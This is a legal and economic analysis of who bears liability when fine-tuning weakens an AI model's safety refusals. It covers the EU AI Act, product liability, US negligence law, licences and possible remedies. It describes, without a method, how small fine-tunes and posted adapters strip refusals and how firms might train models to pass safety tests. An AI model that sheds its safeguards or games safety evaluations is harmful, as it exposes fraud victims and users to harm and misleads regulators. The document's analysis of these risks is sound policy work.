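The amount of computing used in fine-tuning is a poor guide to safety, since 100 ordinary examples can be enough to make a model's refusals collapse. Hacker and Holweg make this objection in *The regulation of fine-tuning* and propose adding a second test called "consequence scanning", a structured review of what could go wrong. A firm would become a provider if it exceeded the computing threshold or if the review revealed a major risk. They expect well-curated industrial data to pass and data from a biased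 or hateful source to fail. The review would catch some dangerous projects, but a reviewer who looks mainly at the data could easily approve the Alpaca dataset, which contains nothing alarming and still weakens refusals. Hacker and Holweg also consider testing every fine-tuned model, which would catch such cases, but they think this would be a considerable burden on firms without the skills to do it.

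Even a firm that crosses the line might not have to test for lost refusals. It would have to evaluate the model's risks only if the base model had systemic risk. Otherwise, it would only have to document its own modification, respect copyright in the new data and summarize those data. Inkling may have systemic risk. With 41 billion weights in use for each token, its training would have taken about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly above the Act's threshold for systemic risk, but this estimate is too rough to be sure.

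According to *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, the original provider implicitly remains responsible for compliance when a change falls below the threshold, even though it didn't make the change. The exception is a firm that markets the modified model under its own name. Hacker and Holweg would apply the same rule to internal tools. In their example, a company that gives staff a GPT-4 assistant called "PromptCompany-GPT" becomes a provider, but could avoid this by calling it "UnicornGPT". On that reading, a European insurer that named a model after itself, as Travelers did, would take on duties it could have avoided with a different name, regardless of how the model handled dangerous requests.

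It is also unclear who has modified a closed model when a customer fine-tunes it through the provider's service. The Commission would decide case by case, and regards control of the weights as an important factor. Since the provider controls the weights of a closed model, this suggests that the provider would be treated as the modifier.

The European Commission has been able to fine providers of foundation models since August 2, 2026. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies. A fine may make a provider more careful, but it doesn't compensate people harmed by misuse of a model, such as the target of a fraudulent email.

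### Changing what a system is for

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, the finished tools that people use. The strictest apply to high-risk systems, such as those for recruitment, credit scoring, or assessing applicants for life and health insurance. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose so that that system becomes high-risk. The compute threshold for models does not apply here.

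Hacker and Holweg treat car insurance as outside the high-risk category, so these rules probably don't apply to the insurer's motor-claims assistant. If the insurer starts using the assistant to price life cover, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it never changes the model's weights. The company that first marketed the system then stops being its provider, but must supply documentation, disclose known failure modes and give the insurer technical access for testing. It can avoid this duty by clearly stating that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one. Such a statement is easy to add, so many suppliers presumably will.

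A related rule requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and whoever supplies the underlying model. Suppliers of free software are exempt unless they supply a general-purpose model. An insurer that downloads open weights may therefore need a contract with the model's developer, even if the two have had no previous contact.

Most of this is still in the future. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a June report by the think tank CERRE, says that the AI Office was still writing its guidelines on substantial modification. By October, European standards bodies had published only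 one of the technical standards that firms are supposed to follow, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated by the European Parliament's research service.

The delay gives most private firms a reason to launch high-risk systems early, because a system already in use when the rules start to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly. The same exemption may then give them a reason to avoid a major retraining, including one that would restore refusals.

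One part of the Omnibus comes much closer to requiring firms to check their safeguards. Since December 2, 2026, the EU has banned the marketing of systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers systems built for this purpose. It also covers systems that lack adequate safeguards if such output is foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification. The preamble lists refusal training and filters among the possible safeguards.

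If a firm fine-tunes an image generator for a clothing catalogue and the generator loses its refusals as a result, the firm could end up marketing a banned system, no matter how little computing it used. The maker of the original generator would have a defence if the generator could produce the output only after significant modification. The ban might not stop people from posting the adapters that Hawkins and colleagues found, because it covers AI systems, and the Act doesn't treat a model on its own as a system.

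### Products, defects and free software

EU countries must bring a new Product Liability Directive into national law by December 9, 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products marketed after that date and explicitly includes software. An injured person must show that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Courts can presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

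The Directive covers death, personal injury, damage to consumers' property and the loss of consumers' data. The policyholder who gets an electric shock in the flooded kitchen may have a claim, although a court would first have to accept that bad advice from a chatbot can be a product defect. The target of the fraudulent email can't claim under the Directive because they lost only money. The Directive therefore protects the customer more than the outsider, whose loss is the clearer externality.

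The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then markets it or puts it into service counts as a manufacturer. Whether fine-tuning is a substantial modification is unsettled. The Directive refers courts to product safety law, and Hacker and Holweg argue that courts should use the AI Act's concept, so that anyone who becomes a new provider under the Act also becomes a new manufacturer. Almost no fine-tuning would qualify if courts also adopted the Commission's compute threshold, but the Commission has stated that its guidelines don't apply to liability law.

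Under general product safety rules, whether a change counts as a substantial modification depends mainly on whether the provider foresaw it in the original risk assessment and whether it increased the risk. A small adapter that removed many refusals could increase the risk. But Thinking Machines Lab writes in its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) that it released the weights partly for fine-tuning and tested versions with suppressed refusals. The insurer could argue that Thinking Machines had foreseen the loss of refusals, so the insurer hadn't substantially modified the model. If that argument worked, it could have the odd result that a provider keeps more of the liability by assessing the risks of fine-tuning more thoroughly.

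The insurer may be liable either way, because it built the finished chatbot from the model, its own documents and an interface. The dispute over substantial modification matters more to a firm that only publishes modified weights.

The Directive does not cover free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who posts an adapter is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for the adapter's defects, which gives companies a reason to test what they download. Thinking Machines would have more trouble claiming the exemption for Inkling, because the company gives away the model's weights but sells training on them.

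If several companies are liable, Hacker and Holweg would divide responsibility by comparing the base model with the modified one. The customizing firm would pay if only the modified model produces the harmful answer at a statistically significant rate, and the provider would pay if the base model already did so. If both companies contributed, the victim could claim the whole amount from either. Under this test, the earlier results suggest that the customizing firm would be responsible for Llama-3.1-8B, and that both companies would be responsible for Ministral-8B, which already answered many harmful requests before fine-tuning.

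The comparison requires access to the base model. According to Doubleword's *Inkling*, the hosting company shut the model down on October 30, 2026, less than four months after its release. A former customer could still download the weights, but would need at least 600 gigabytes of GPU memory to run even the compressed version.

Victims with other kinds of loss must rely on national law, where they usually have to prove fault. The Commission proposed a separate directive that would have made this easier in AI cases, but later withdrew it. Hacker and Holweg think courts will nevertheless expect everyone in the supply chain to take precautions that match their control over the system. They cite a 2013 ruling in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google could be liable for defamatory search suggestions once it knew about them. A similar rule would require the insurer to act after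 a complaint about its chatbot, but would give less protection to anyone harmed before the first complaint.

### American courts and California's AB 316

The United States has no federal law on AI liability, so courts apply ordinary negligence and product liability, which vary from state to state.

In a negligence case, the claimant has to show that the firm owed a duty of care, failed to meet it and caused the loss as a result. American judges often describe the required care with a formula from a 1947 ruling by Judge Learned Hand. A firm should take a precaution if the burden of taking it (B) is less than the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss (L). In the earlier illustration, testing costs $20,000 and lowers expected harm by $70,000, so a firm that skips it is negligent under this formula.

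The fraud victim still faces two obstacles. Many states restrict negligence claims between strangers when the loss is purely financial, and the firm will argue that the fraudster caused the harm. A claimant with a physical injury has a stronger case.

Product liability applies to a chatbot only if it counts as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her son, who had used a chatbot app. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida treated the app as a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The judge also let a claim proceed against Google as the maker of a component, because the complaint alleged that Google had substantially participated in integrating its model into the app. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed either point.

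The claim against Google matters for fine-tuning. Under the usual American rule, the maker of a non-defective component isn't liable for a defective finished product unless it substantially participated in the integration that caused the defect. A provider that trains a customer's model on its own servers is easier to describe as a participant than one that only releases weights for download. But a component can also be defective itself. Hacker and Holweg cite a 1995 Ohio case in which the court accepted that failing to design against foreseeable misuse can be a design defect. A claimant could argue that a base model has such a defect if its refusals collapse after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. No court is known to have decided that question.

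California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, expressly covers people who modify AI as well as those who develop or use it. None of them can defend a case by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. AB 316 doesn't create a new right to damages, though, and it leaves other defences intact. The insurer can still argue that it couldn't have foreseen the harm, that somebody else was at fault, or that the fraudster would have used another model.

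### What contracts and licences add

In their 2025 terms, OpenAI and Anthropic both promised to defend business customers against claims that the service or its output infringed someone's intellectual property. Neither promised to compensate people injured or defrauded by a customer's chatbot. The licences for open-weight models usually offer no legal protection. Inkling is released under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, and Llama 3.1 under a licence Meta wrote itself.

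| Terms | Permitted uses | Warranty of safety | Who covers claims by others | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | Those its usage policies allow | None | OpenAI covers intellectual property; the customer covers claims about its own application | Cover continues if the customer had the right to use its training files |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Those its usage policy allows | None | Anthropic covers intellectual property; the customer covers claims about its own data or prohibited uses | No cover for claims that arise from the customer's data or changes |
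| Apache 2.0 (Inkling) | Any | None | Nobody, unless the firm chooses to offer cover | The firm must mark the files it changed |
| Llama 3.1 licence | Those Meta's policy allows; the largest companies need separate permission | None | The firm covers Meta | The same terms apply |

OpenAI's protection therefore still partly applies after fine-tuning, though it also lapses if the customer ignores or disables the safety features. Anthropic's protection is less useful to a firm that fine-tunes, because a claim about a tuned model will often involve the firm's own data. Firms that tune Claude on Amazon's cloud would also need to check Amazon's terms.

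All four arrangements leave the customizing firm with most of the risk of physical or financial harm. That could be efficient if it led the firm to run the final safety test, but none of the four sets of terms requires the firm to measure refusals after fine-tuning. Thinking Machines recommends that developers evaluate Inkling for their own use case and add filters, particularly for applications open to the public, but developers can easily ignore this recommendation.

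The terms can also depend on where a firm gets the model. For example, Nvidia applies its own agreements to Inkling on its trial service, in addition to Apache 2.0. The recorded licence also often changes from one derivative to the next.

The EU AI Act's open-source exemptions depend partly on a model's licence. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence isn't open-source if it requires extra permission above a certain number of users. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires this above 700 million monthly users, so the model doesn't qualify. Apache 2.0 meets the licence condition, but a model with systemic risk loses the exemptions under any licence. The guidelines also allow proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses, so a developer can prohibit some misuse without giving up open-source status.

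### Which remedies reach care and volume

A better rule would make firms take more care and would also reduce the number of models where fine-tuning does more harm than good. The earlier example of a firm with five projects shows how the main options differ. Each model causes $100,000 of expected harm, or $30,000 if the firm spends $20,000 on testing and repair. Suppose the firm can always be identified, has enough money to pay for the harm, and bears none of it unless a rule makes it pay.

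| Rule | Does the firm test? | Models | Net gain to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 5 | −$225,000 |
| Flat tax of $30,000 per model | No | 4 | −$150,000 |
| Compulsory insurance, if the insurer can't see test results | No | 0 | $0 |
| Negligence or compulsory testing | Yes | 5 | $25,000 |
| Strict liability, or compulsory insurance priced on test results | Yes | 3 | $65,000 |

Strict liability does best in this example because it influences both how much care developers take and how much customizing they do. But the example leaves out developers who can't pay damages or can't be traced, and risky projects could move to them. Strict liability could also seriously damage open research, because a laboratory that publishes weights would have to pay for harm caused by every later user. Most of the experiments on lost refusals, and nearly all the repairs, used published weights. If laboratories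 stopped releasing them, outsiders would find it much harder to discover or fix such problems.

Under a negligence rule, firms that take precautions face less liability, but a judge would have to decide how much testing was enough. Two studies tested the same base model after training on versions of the Alpaca dataset, and one found almost no loss of safety while the other found a large loss. Each side could hire an expert to defend the test that favored its case, and a small firm couldn't know in advance which test would satisfy a court. A recognized industry test would help, but firms might train their models to pass it.

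Compulsory testing works even when victims can't trace the harm and the firm is poor, but it is expensive if it covers every model. If 200,000 fine-tuned models are in service, as in the earlier hypothetical, testing each for $4,450 would cost $890 million, much of it for tools that only staff can open. Using the $11 check instead would cost $2.2 million. The cost to researchers could be unreasonable. Cao and colleagues would have had to spend about $614,000 testing the 138 versions they made to study lost safety. Legislators could avoid most of these costs by exempting unreleased models and requiring the full test only for those open to the public. They would also need to put some duty on providers, because a weak rule for customizing firms alone can lead providers to do less of the safety work that customers would have paid for.

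Compulsory insurance encourages firms to take care only if insurers can see test results. If they can't, the fair premium in the example is $100,000 for every model, and the firm abandons even its best project. Many American insurers are now trying to exclude generative AI from their policies, so a requirement introduced today could also leave small firms unable to buy the cover they need.

Duties on hosts would be easier to enforce, because a few large companies host many models. Hugging Face gains about 80,000 models a month. One pass of the automated tests costs about $0.94 for a model the size of Qwen3-8B, so screening them all would cost around $75,000 a month. Much of that money would be wasted testing models that never refused anything, and a host that feared penalties might delete the uncensored models researchers need to study safeguards. Screening uploads would miss the insurer's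 private adapter, though the duty could extend to companies that run customers' models. A duty to act on complaints, like the one in the German case, would be less intrusive, but it would usually begin after someone had been harmed.

A tax does the least to make a firm careful unless it depends on test results. If the government charged $100,000 for an untested model and $30,000 for a tested one, the firm would behave as it does under strict liability, and no victim would have to find the firm. But the government would need to know how much harm each kind of model causes, which nobody knows. Taxing computing instead would be simple but almost useless, because collecting $30,000 from a $13 training run would require a tax rate of about 230,000%, and a harmless maths adapter would be taxed at the same rate.
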